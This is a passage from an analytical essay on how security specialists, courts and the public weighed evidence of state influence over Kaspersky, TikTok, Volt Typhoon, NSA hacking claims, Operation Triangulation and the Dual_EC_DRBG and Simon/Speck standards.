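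A third position was that whether to avoid Kaspersky's software depended on the customer. In December 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments against using Russian antivirus software on systems that held secret information. Its technical director, Ian Levy, saw little sense in removing Kaspersky's software everywhere. Most later restrictions followed this pattern. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026) lists restrictions on government devices or public bodies in Canada, Australia, Italy and Romania, so the American ban on private sales is unusually broad.

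Kaspersky's defenders also point out, with some justification, that the argument would apply to other countries' software. *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (Schneier, 2024) points readers to a heavily redacted US intelligence memo in which analysts acknowledged that all antivirus software has invasive access to customers' data. They singled out Kaspersky because Russian law would require it to cooperate with requests for data. One anonymous commenter objected that the memo "doesn't even accuse Kaspersky Labs of anything". The remark is accurate, but it treats the lack of an accusation as a weakness, when claims about legal exposure normally don't include one. Other commenters replied that American agencies can compel American companies too.

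That reply gives a Brazilian hospital good reason to worry about American software as well as Russian software. It doesn't help the US Defense Department, for which the two risks are far from equal. The risk depends on who the customer is, whether the supplier's government has a reason to harm them, and what the supplier could do if it wanted to refuse its government's demands.

Some engineers regretted the bans partly because of Kaspersky's research. The company had exposed the Equation Group in 2015 and later found spyware on its own employees' iPhones. Customers who suspected that Western companies might overlook Western spy tools valued a non-Western supplier. Several commenters on Schneier's blog made this argument, but they did not show that American products had ignored such tools. The research suggests that Kaspersky's staff are skilled and willing to embarrass Washington, but it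 is poor evidence of how they would respond to the FSB.

In 2026 Kaspersky argued that BSI's fears had not come true. Four years without a known attack on German customers is some evidence for this, because Russia had strong reasons to use any access it had. But Der Spiegel reported that the company's German business had fallen by about 80%, so there were fewer customers to attack. Successful spying also might not have come to light.

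### Transparency centres

Kaspersky responded to its accusers mainly with a programme it announced in October 2017. It opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, and others later, where governments and business customers can examine its source code, updates and detection rules. Visitors can also build the software from the source and compare it with the version on sale, which inspectors of Huawei's code in Banbury had struggled for years to do. The company also moved the processing of threat data from Europe, North America and some Asian countries to Switzerland. Its *Call for more evidence in cybersecurity* urged governments to judge suppliers by international standards and independent tests.

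A competent visitor to such a centre could learn, for example, whether the code contains a fixed password, how the software chooses which files to upload, and whether the product matches its source. A clean result should make a backdoor in the current version seem less likely. But there is far more code than a visitor can read closely, and updates arrive every day. The visitor also can't see what happens to the data once it reaches the company.

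The table compares three safeguards with the harms that the Commerce Department feared.

| Possible harm | Reading the source code | Keeping data in Switzerland | Independent check of every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access already in the product | Could reveal it | No effect | Could reveal it |
| Malicious update for chosen customers | No effect | No effect | Could stop it |
| New rules that search users' files | Shows that they are possible | Helps if staff in Russia can't reach the data | Could reveal the rule |
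| Protection withheld from chosen customers | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Customers' weaknesses passed to hackers | No effect | Helps if staff in Russia can't reach the data | No effect |

The independent check would be the most useful of these safeguards if customers' computers refused any update that the checker had not approved. The Register reported in July 2024 that Kaspersky had proposed something similar, a third-party review of its products, updates and detection rules, and that, by the company's account, the Commerce Department had turned it down. The checker would have to work fast enough not to delay protection against new viruses, and the company could still withhold a detection rule.

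According to Kaspersky, BSI also ignored the company's offers of tests and audits in early 2022. An audit could not have shown what the Russian state would do, but it might have established whether staff in Moscow could reach German customers' data, which was relevant to BSI's warning. Accepting the offers would also have left the agency less open to the charge that it had already made up its mind.

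The Swiss arrangement came into question in October 2026, when Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed around the world shortly after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reported that nobody had officially confirmed a link and that it was unclear whether Kaspersky's systems still depended on Russian data centres. Kaspersky blamed technical problems and said that antivirus protection and updates were working normally. Its promise about Switzerland concerned threat data, so even a confirmed link would show only that the failed services relied on Russian data centres.

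## TikTok from code analysis to opinion polls

By 2023 TikTok said its short-video app had more than 150 million monthly users in the United States. Its owner, ByteDance, had its headquarters in Beijing, and American critics argued that the Chinese government could force the company to hand over users' data and to promote some videos and bury others. Researchers could download the app and study it, but the data and most of the recommendation system were on the company's servers.

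### Taking the app apart

The most careful early study came from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance and censorship. *TikTok vs Douyin* (Lin, 2021) compared the Android version of TikTok with Douyin, ByteDance's app for the Chinese market, which shares much of TikTok's code.

Lin modified a phone so that a computer could read the apps' encrypted traffic. The test imitated a new user who opened the app, refused every permission request and scrolled through the first few videos. The program was far too large to read in full, so Lin found the relevant parts by searching the code for the names of the data fields the phone had sent.

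Some of the traffic had a second, custom layer of encryption. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had speculated in 2020 that this layer might hide records of what users typed. Lin captured the data just before the app encrypted it and found device details and performance logs, but no keystrokes. Lin did not check whether TikTok collected keystrokes in some other way.

TikTok collected a lot of information about phones and viewing habits and passed some of it to Facebook, which was normal for the industry. Lin did not see it collect contacts, photos or locations without permission. Unlike Douyin, TikTok could not download and run new code without asking the user. But it still contained dormant code written for Douyin, and the company's servers could switch some features on. Lin found no harmful feature that the servers could activate, but had examined only a small part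 of the code.

To test for censorship, Lin's program searched TikTok for 5,420 keyword combinations that the Chinese messaging app WeChat was known to block. Of the 4,685 searches that returned a response, four showed no results. Three mentioned self-harm, and the fourth worked normally when Lin tried it again months later. Douyin restricted 158 of the 392 combinations that Lin managed to test there.

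Deleted posts were harder to interpret. Lin's team tracked 28,051 posts in the spring of 2020 and found that 279 had disappeared and stayed unavailable. At least 16 of these criticised China or portrayed it negatively, but similar posts usually remained, and users might have deleted their own. Lin called the evidence of censorship inconclusive.

### Citizen Lab's findings in Congress

In his *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* on 23 March 2023, TikTok's chief executive, Chew (2023), said Citizen Lab had found no overt data transmission to the Chinese government and no contact with servers in China. His wording closely followed an explainer that Citizen Lab (2021) had published with Lin's study, but he left out the caveat that came next, that servers elsewhere might have passed the data on to China.

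In *My statement on TikTok's continuing references to Citizen Lab research*, the lab's director, Deibert (2023), said he was disappointed that executives kept presenting the work as "somehow exculpatory". His researchers had analysed only the app and could not see what happened to data after it reached TikTok's servers. A committee member had Deibert's tweet on the subject entered into the hearing record.

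Deibert was right that a clean app does not rebut an exposure claim, but his lab had made the misuse easier. In its explainer, the lab had answered a question about US national security by stating that TikTok's "program features and code do not pose a threat". The explainer's remark about Chinese servers also suggested more than the full study could support. Lin could not find out where TikTok's own servers were because all of the app's traffic went through Akamai, whose machines relay data from points near the user.

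Other readers also drew different conclusions from Lin's study. CPO Magazine, a data protection trade publication, took it as further reason to think the security case against TikTok was mostly speculative. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which grades technology companies on their policies, wrote that it was "hard to say" whether a Chinese parent company put TikTok's users at greater risk. The second reading was more accurate because Lin's method could not show what ByteDance might do with the data.

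### The Internet 2.0 report

In July 2022 Internet 2.0, a security firm in Canberra, reached a much more alarming conclusion from the same kind of evidence. After examining TikTok's Android and iPhone apps for 12 days, it accused TikTok of "excessive data harvesting". It reported that the app checked a phone's location at least once an hour, kept asking for access to contacts until the user agreed, and connected to infrastructure in mainland China. The firm wrote the analysis for "policy makers and legislators", and its web page also promoted Malcore, the analysis platform it had used.

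In *Please create good tiktok(-analyse)s*, the German security research group zerforschung reviewed Internet 2.0's claims about TikTok and judged them mostly nonsense. Users had to approve most of the listed permissions, and most had an obvious purpose in a video app. Users could keep refusing access to their contacts and still use the app. The app could not read some of the serial numbers on Internet 2.0's list because it neither had nor requested the necessary permissions. Internet 2.0 itself had conceded that it could not tell whether some of the device data ever left the phone.

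The alleged Chinese connection was based on an internet address registered to a cloud company. As zerforschung pointed out, an address alone does not show where a server is or what TikTok uses it for. The group also ran a privacy-friendly email app through an automated scanner of the kind it thought Internet 2.0 had used. The app scored 29 out of 100, a "critical risk".

These are good reasons for doubt, because anyone with a phone and the Android documentation can check them. The report also gave no baseline for "excessive". Marketing Brew's *TikTok is collecting an 'excessive' amount of data from users, report suggests* (2022) noted that Internet 2.0 had not compared TikTok with the rest of the industry. Both studies could still be right on some details, because they covered versions more than two years apart, and Lin had found that TikTok's East and Southeast Asian version declared a location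 permission that its version for other countries did not.

The report did well politically. An Australian senator reposted a newspaper story about it, *TikTok data harvesting 'excessive, alarming'* (Mason, 2022). The story also mentioned TikTok's recent admission that staff in China could access Australian users' data. That admission supported the exposure claim far better than anything Internet 2.0 had found in the code.

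### The journalists' data

In October 2022 Forbes reported that a ByteDance team planned to use TikTok to monitor the locations of particular Americans. TikTok replied that it could not have done so in the way Forbes described, because it did not collect precise GPS locations from American users.

ByteDance then hired a law firm to investigate, and in December it admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data. Wagner (2022) reports in *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust* that members of the internal audit team were trying to find out who had leaked information to the press. They examined the journalists' IP addresses, which reveal a device's approximate location, to see whether the journalists had interacted with TikTok employees. TikTok's reply about GPS may have been true, but it did not address the accusation.

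One of the journalists worked for the Financial Times and another had worked for BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed News reported that two of the four employees responsible were based in China. It also reported that Forbes said ByteDance had tracked its reporters too. All four employees lost their jobs. Chew condemned the "misguided attempt" in his testimony three months later.

The admission is strong evidence because it ran against the company's interest. It showed that ByteDance staff, including some in China, could access data on users abroad and had misused it against critics, but not that the Chinese government had asked for anything. Lin's method could not have detected this kind of abuse, since the employees did not need any unusual code in the app.

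TikTok's remedy was Project Texas, a plan to store American users' data with the US company Oracle, under the control of a separate subsidiary with nearly 1,500 staff. Chew told the committee that TikTok had already spent about $1.5 billion on it and that Oracle had begun inspecting the source code. He argued that the Chinese government would have no way to reach the data once TikTok had deleted its older copies. The plan went further than the code inspections that Huawei and Kaspersky had offered, because it covered the servers as well as the product. But outsiders still had to trust TikTok and Oracle that the data was protected, and ByteDance still owned TikTok.

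### Measuring what TikTok shows

The claim that China could influence which videos TikTok shows is harder to test, because each user sees a different feed. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) counted hashtags. The institute, which works with Rutgers University, copied this method from TikTok, which had used it a month earlier to defend its record on the Israel-Hamas war.

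Its analysts compared the number of posts under each hashtag on Instagram and on TikTok. Because Instagram had more users, the analysts expected 1.5 to 2 posts there for each one on TikTok. The ratios for popular culture and US politics were roughly in that range, but those for topics sensitive to the Chinese government were not.

| Topic of hashtags | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
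| Expected from user numbers | 1.5 to 2 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |

By contrast, hashtags supporting Kashmiri independence had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. The institute concluded there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content to suit the Chinese government.

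The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed rebuttal. The counts included every post since each platform began, but Instagram started in 2010 and TikTok reached the international market in 2017. Debates that peaked between those years would therefore have many posts on Instagram and few on TikTok. TikTok's users were also younger and might care about different subjects. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* also criticized the study's design.

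Cato's objection is sound for Tibet, but its rebuttal contains a mistake. Cato cited surges of American interest in Tibet in 2008 and 2016 and said both occurred when Instagram already had hundreds of millions of users, although Instagram did not exist in 2008. The objection is weaker for Ukraine, because both platforms were large when Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. Differences in age and nationality between their users could still explain some of that gap.

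A more basic problem with the method is that a high ratio could mean either that TikTok suppresses a subject or that Instagram amplifies it. India, which controls part of Kashmir, banned TikTok in 2020 but still allows Instagram, so the two platforms have very different audiences for that dispute. The Kashmir figure, about ten times the total for all the US political hashtags in the sample, could also be a counting error, for instance if the tool recorded views as posts. Hashtag totals measure what people posted, not what TikTok's algorithm recommended.

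Soon after the study appeared, TikTok disabled the tool the analysts had used to count posts, saying that people had misused it to draw inaccurate conclusions. The Network Contagion Research Institute complained that nobody could replicate its findings anymore. Even if TikTok's stated reason was sincere, removing the tool was a poor answer to a weak study, because a company confident in its record had a reason to keep it and show where the study went wrong.

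The institute's next study was better designed. Its analysts created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to Net Influencer, and posed as American teenagers. They searched for subjects sensitive to the Chinese government and classified the first 300 videos that came up. This removed the difference in users' ages and measured what each platform showed people, at least in its search results. KQED's *TikTok Stacking Algorithms in Chinese Government's Favor, Study Claims* reported the institute's argument that much of the pro-China content came from media outlets and influencers linked to the state. If so, Chinese propagandists use TikTok, but they could do that without the company's help.

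The analysts also surveyed 1,214 Americans. People who spent more than three hours a day on TikTok had attitudes roughly 50% more favourable to China than people who did not use it. More time on TikTok was still linked to a better opinion of China's human rights record after the researchers adjusted for demographics and use of other platforms. But a one-time survey can't show whether TikTok improved people's opinion of China or whether people who already liked China spent more time on TikTok.

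*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues) was published in January 2025 after peer review. The editor and one of the two reviewers worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military institution. Chinese readers might discount the review for that reason, but they would do better to criticise the study's design. In 2023 the institute had written of a "strong possibility" and called for more research. In the follow-up, it assessed that the Chinese Communist Party was using algorithmic manipulation to change users' beliefs. Better measurements of search results gave stronger evidence that TikTok's content differs from its rivals', but they could not show who had ordered the difference.

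Academic audits of TikTok's feed have had similar limits. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found a political lean with no obvious link to Chinese policy, and a skew can have many causes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly. A specialist who reruns an audit and gets a different result therefore can't easily tell whether the first team made a mistake or TikTok changed its system.

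### The Supreme Court and the classified evidence

In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Members of Congress had received classified briefings, but the public case relied on what China might do. *The Lessons of Tik Tok*, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of confrontation with China, noted that an 18-page House committee report documented no proven case of China using the app against Americans. The paper also quoted Rob Joyce, then the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director, who considered TikTok more a "loaded gun" than a smoking gun.

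On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in an unsigned opinion. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech but applied an intermediate test rather than the strictest one. The intermediate test requires an important government interest and a law that fits it reasonably well. The justices accepted the government's interest in preventing China from using its control over ByteDance to collect sensitive data on some 170 million Americans. TikTok agreed that this aim was important but argued that China was unlikely to collect the data this way because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The Court deferred to the government's prediction because the government can act on national security risks without waiting for proof of harm.

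The government had also argued that China could covertly manipulate what Americans watched. The Court did not need to accept that argument, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The disputed hashtag studies therefore did not affect the outcome.

The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers were not allowed to see. The justices based their decision only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this and wrote that secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns. Specialists can therefore check everything the Court relied on. They can disagree with its forecast of Chinese behaviour, but they can't infer from the ruling whether the classified evidence was strong or weak.

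The Quincy Institute criticised the Court for deferring to a threat that was only potential, though every exposure claim concerns a potential threat. It made a better criticism of the remedy, observing that the government had not fully assessed whether barriers such as Project Texas could work, and that American data brokers can sell much of the same information with few restrictions.

### What the polls measured

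The Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question about TikTok and national security in May 2023 and in early 2025. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so the results represent American adults well. *Majority of Americans say TikTok is a threat to national security* (Pew Research Center) covers the first survey, of 5,101 adults, and *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025) covers the second, of 5,123.

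| View of TikTok | 15–21 May 2023 | 24 Feb.–2 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor threat, all adults | 59% | 49% |
| Major threat, all adults | 29% | 21% |
| Not a threat | 17% | 23% |
| Not sure | 23% | 27% |
| Major or minor threat, Republicans | 70% | 54% |
| Major or minor threat, Democrats | 53% | 46% |

In 2023, about four in ten TikTok users saw the app as a threat. Among adults under 30, 13% called it a major threat, compared with 46% of those aged 65 or over. In 2025, 12% of users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users. Solution aversion could explain some of that gap, but people who distrust an app are also less likely to install it.

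McClain's survey also asked for reasons. Among the 34% of adults who supported a ban, 83% cited the risk to users' data as a major reason and 75% cited Chinese ownership. Among the 32% who opposed one, 61% (about a fifth of all adults) cited a lack of evidence that TikTok was a threat. Among opponents, 67% of TikTok users gave that reason, compared with 51% of non-users. Users may have followed the debate more closely, or they may have demanded more proof because they did not want to lose the app.

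The evidence does not obviously explain the fall in suspicion. Between the two surveys, researchers published new accusations about TikTok's content, the Supreme Court accepted the government's case on data, and nobody showed that the app had become safer. People may have relaxed after two more years without visible harm, or lost interest once the 2023 hearing was over.

Party leadership explains some of the change. As president in 2020, Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok because of the risk to Americans' data, but in March 2024 he came out against a ban. In January 2025 he took credit for bringing the app back after it went offline for about 12 hours. *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok* (Soler and Schaffner, 2025) linked the reversal to his alliances with technology billionaires, including a major donor who had invested in TikTok. In Pew's surveys, the share of people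 who saw a threat fell by 16 points among Republicans and 7 among Democrats, as would be expected if loyalty to Trump influenced opinion.

But the timing fits less well. Support for a ban had already dropped from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn, months before Trump changed his position. Pew did not ask about the security threat between 2023 and 2025, so its polls cannot show how much of the fall among Republicans came after his reversal. Many Republicans also kept their earlier view for some time. Before the 2024 election, nearly 70% of Republicans favoured banning TikTok unless China sold it to an American company, compared with about half of Democrats. Soler and Schaffner found this in early data from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of tens of thousands of Americans.

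Overall, 54% of respondents in that study supported a ban, far more than the 34% in Pew's 2025 survey. The results differ at least partly because the election study offered a sale as an alternative and reported only support or opposition, while a third of Pew's respondents were not sure. A politician could accurately cite the first figure to claim that the public wanted a ban, or the second to claim that it did not.

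In January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under a fifth. If Americans mainly feared Chinese ownership, suspicion of TikTok should fall in both parties. If they follow party leaders, it should fall among Republicans and hold steady or rise among Democrats, since Trump had backed the deal. Soler and Schaffner expected something like the second pattern, because Republicans' views of Twitter had improved and Democrats' had worsened after Elon Musk bought it.

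Running the test would require asking Pew's 2023 question again. Pew's October 2026 survey measured only how many people get news on the app. Matsa (2026) reported in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that 39% of adults under 30 regularly got news there, up from 9% in 2020. But people may keep using an app they distrust, as many did in 2023.

These polls don't measure what specialists thought, because they surveyed ordinary adults and even a large national sample would include too few security researchers to analyse on their own. The word "threat" also covers claims that a specialist would judge separately. Someone who accepts all of Lin's findings but worries about Chinese law might call TikTok a threat, and so might someone who believes the app records every keystroke.

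## How specialists received claims from China, Russia and the NSA

Western governments and firms made most of the accusations against Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok, but Chinese and Russian agencies make accusations too. Comparing how Western specialists receive Chinese and Russian claims with how they receive claims from the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows whether they discount every publisher with a motive or only foreign ones. The NSA is a useful comparison because it breaks foreign codes and also helps write the standards that protect everyone's data.

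### China's denial of Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into American critical infrastructure. Microsoft named the group Volt Typhoon. The hackers relied mainly on tools already on their victims' computers, so they left few files behind. Microsoft and the agencies published indicators of compromise but did not explain how they connected the group to the Chinese government.

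China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) responded in April 2024 with *Volt Typhoon* (2024), subtitled "A Conspiratorial Swindling Campaign". CVERC rightly complained that evidence for the attribution was missing. It theorized that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal gang, which American agencies had passed off as a Chinese threat to win bigger budgets.

The analysts took the 29 file fingerprints that Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies had published and looked them up on VirusTotal, a Google service that runs suspicious files and records which internet addresses they contact. VirusTotal held 13 of the files and linked them to five addresses. The same five addresses appeared in a report by the security firm ThreatMon on Dark Power, a ransomware gang. CVERC concluded that the two groups were connected.

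Anyone could repeat these steps, but the inference from them is very weak. Two of the five addresses were each linked to all 13 files. All five are in ranges belonging to Microsoft or to Akamai and Edgecast, companies that deliver web content for many thousands of customers. A Windows test machine contacts addresses like these on its own to check certificates or look for updates, whatever file it is running, so two unrelated investigations could easily record the same ones.

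CVERC's analysts also found that ThreatMon's list of addresses was missing from its page and was underneath the picture on the report's back cover. In a second report, in July 2024, CVERC explained this by citing an anonymous source at ThreatMon. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the source had described pressure from US government departments.

The firms whose work CVERC had used objected within days. ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, called the allegation "entirely false and baseless" in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company had removed the indicators because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. Trellix, which CVERC had also cited, said its research did not support a link between Volt Typhoon and Dark Power. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* described a third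 misreading. The security company Mandiant had written that it had not itself seen Volt Typhoon break into a particular brand of network device. CVERC treated this as contradicting a US government warning that the group had been attacking such devices.

All three firms sell to Western customers and had reason to distance themselves from Beijing. But they were also well placed to say what their own research supported, and Yüceler's explanation fits the addresses, which indicate very little. Other reactions focused more on the publisher than on the argument. Both articles in The Record pointed out CVERC's spelling mistakes, including a "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University", and quoted a consultant at the American security firm SentinelOne who suspected that propagandists had helped write the report.

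In its third report, in October 2024, CVERC (2024) called the affair a "House of Cards farce". SC Media noted that the report claimed support from more than 50 cybersecurity experts without naming them. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in the report, only old American leaks. CVERC's 60-page report mentioned Section 702 of a US surveillance law 13 times, which SentinelOne took as an attempt to weaken American support for a power that helps US agencies track Chinese hackers.

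In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the Volt Typhoon attacks at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" and reported that the Americans present took them as a warning about Taiwan. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, commented "No surprise." In 2017 he had criticized the Journal's story about Kaspersky for relying on unnamed sources.

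He had better grounds for belief this time, because several competing firms had by then published their own findings on Volt Typhoon. Still, the report is weaker evidence than its headlines imply. An admission against interest is strong evidence when people can hear it from the person making it, but this one reached the public through unnamed people, at least one of them a former official of the government making the accusation. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected to this sourcing. China's foreign ministry called the story a distortion.

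### The evidence in Chinese accusations

China's accusations against the NSA had a poor reputation before 2024. SentinelOne reviewed them in February of that year and found that until 2023 they mostly recycled leaked American documents. In a Chinese industry association's summary of US hacking, fewer than a third of the nearly 150 citations were to Chinese security companies. In July 2023 Chinese state media reported an American attack on earthquake sensors in Wuhan and cited a technical report that SentinelOne could not find.

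SentinelOne's researchers blamed China's secrecy laws, not a lack of skill, for the missing technical evidence, and they advised analysts to challenge the claims instead of ignoring them. The Chinese security firm Antiy replied that SentinelOne had counted only recordings of network traffic as evidence while avoiding two decades of research and leaks about American spying. Antiy had a point, since leaked documents are good evidence that the NSA hacks foreign networks, but they can't show that it hacked a particular Chinese institute in a particular year.

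Hardly any Western specialist disputed that the NSA hacks Chinese targets. Uren (2024), in *China vs. World*, did not doubt it either but found China's reports "woefully lacking in concrete information". Risky Business (2022), the security news service that also publishes his newsletter, had complained that most of the earlier reports looked copied from Wikipedia. It was somewhat more impressed when CVERC and the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 finally named a recent victim, a university in Xi'an that does military research.

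Specialists were more receptive to claims backed by better evidence. In February 2022 Pangu Lab, a Chinese research group, published a 50-page analysis of a Linux backdoor it had found in 2013. It attributed the backdoor to the Equation Group, the presumed NSA team. The key that opened the backdoor was among files that the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the Equation Group and leaked. Schneier (2022), in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, repeated the finding and the claim of 287 targets in 45 countries without warning readers that the research was Chinese.

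On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which sets China's standard time. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry's WeChat post contained no evidence. But CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, published a technical account the same day, which Huanqiu carried as *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* (the title begins "Ironclad proof").

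According to CNCERT, the attackers infected the phones of more than ten staff members from March 2022 and took a network administrator's login details from one of them. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to an office computer more than 80 times. They later installed 42 tools and modules to keep their access, build encrypted tunnels and steal data. The code of the data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA program that the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017. CNCERT also listed some of the servers used to control the attack.

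Other network operators can search their records for those servers. To judge how closely the tools resemble DanderSpritz, analysts need the tools themselves. DanderSpritz has leaked, so another group could have copied it. CNCERT dated most of the modules to 2016–2018, but attackers can falsify such dates.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* first said that Chinese authorities had provided no evidence, and later carried a correction. It also said that no ally of China and no private firm had supported the claim. Two specialists, The Grugq and Uren (2025), took the claim seriously enough to analyze it on their podcast, *Between Two Nerds*, in an episode titled "NSA gets its mojo back!" The NSA told CyberScoop that it does not confirm or deny such allegations (*China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack*). Feng (2026), in *China rejects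 US cyber smear*, reported that a Chinese spokesman was still citing the case in August 2026, at a press conference where he dismissed a new American accusation because it "lacks evidence".

### Operation Triangulation

CNCERT wrote that the attackers had infected the phones through Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign that Kaspersky had exposed two years earlier. American agencies had banned Kaspersky's products by then, so the company had reason to embarrass Washington.

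On 1 June 2023 Kaspersky reported that it had found spyware on its own employees' iPhones after noticing strange traffic on the office Wi-Fi. Apple does not let users inspect a phone's system files, so the researchers searched backups of the phones. They found traces of infection going back to 2019. The attackers sent an iMessage with a hidden attachment, which infected the phone without the owner touching anything. Kaspersky published the addresses of the attackers' servers and a free program that checked a phone's backup for infection. It did not say who was responsible.

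The same day, Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had uncovered an American spying operation on several thousand iPhones in Russia, including some belonging to foreign diplomats. It also alleged that Apple worked closely with the NSA. The FSB published no evidence of this, and Apple denied ever having built a backdoor for any government. The charge was also useful to Russian officials, since the Kremlin had reportedly been telling staff to give up their iPhones.

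Apple confirmed the part of the claim that others could test. On 21 June it fixed two of the flaws and credited three Kaspersky researchers by name. Two days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to install the fixes, although those agencies were not allowed to run Kaspersky's software. In December the researchers explained all four flaws at a hackers' conference in Hamburg, and specialists regarded the technical claim as settled.

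The Hamburg talk could have revived the charge against Apple. The attackers had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to bypass a hardware protection, and Kaspersky's researchers did not know how the attackers had learned of it. Some readers suspected a backdoor, but as with the ESP32 chip, an undocumented feature was not enough to show one. The researchers thought Apple's engineers had probably included the feature for testing or by mistake. Hector Martin, a developer who adapts Linux to Apple computers, recognised part of the mechanism as an ordinary error-correction code, which also pointed to a debugging feature.

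Specialists could set aside the FSB's claim about Apple and still think the spyware might be American. Kaspersky's evidence was consistent with an operation by the United States or by any other government that could develop or buy four unknown flaws. Antiy's *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration* went further than Kaspersky had, describing Kaspersky's June report as an exposure of US intelligence agencies. CVERC had similarly drawn conclusions from ThreatMon's data that ThreatMon did not accept.

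### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers produce them with random number generators. The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in a 2006 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body.

The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. It keeps a secret number s, multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to get the next value of s.

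Whoever chose the points P and Q could have picked a number d and set P equal to d times Q. They could then multiply one output, s times Q, by d to get s times P, which gives the generator's next secret number and therefore everything it will produce afterwards. The generator trims 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer little time. Nobody else can find d from P and Q.

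Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed this in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They argued that a backdoor could exist and that the standard did not explain where the points had come from, but said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting one. Schneier publicised the talk that November and advised people not to use the generator. Many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it, because it was slow and slightly biased.

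They were wrong about that. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in a widely used software toolkit in 2004. In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The New York Times connected this programme to the generator. NIST promptly advised against using it and later withdrew it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

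Nobody has published the number d, and the NSA has not admitted to having it. But its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers found the potential trapdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable. The flaw, presumed to be the NSA's, also harmed an American company. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that intruders had replaced the point Q with one of their own.

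The accusations against the NSA came from its own country. Two employees of an American company pointed out the weakness, an American contractor supplied evidence that it was deliberate, and many of the angriest critics were American. NIST's outside advisers told it to rely less on the NSA's expertise.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, a few weeks after the first Snowden stories. Both were fast and designed for small devices such as sensors. The agency then proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where experts appointed by national bodies vote on encryption standards.

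Reuters reported in September 2017 that delegates from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, had resisted the NSA's proposed ciphers for about three years. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman said he did not trust the designers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but conceded that trust in the US government's representatives had vanished after Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee abandoned the proposal in April 2018.

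There is still no known practical attack on the full Simon and Speck ciphers. Researchers have broken only shortened versions with roughly 70% of the scrambling rounds. The ciphers also contain nothing like the unexplained points P and Q in Dual EC, so a hidden weakness would have to lie in the design itself, where outsiders could find it.

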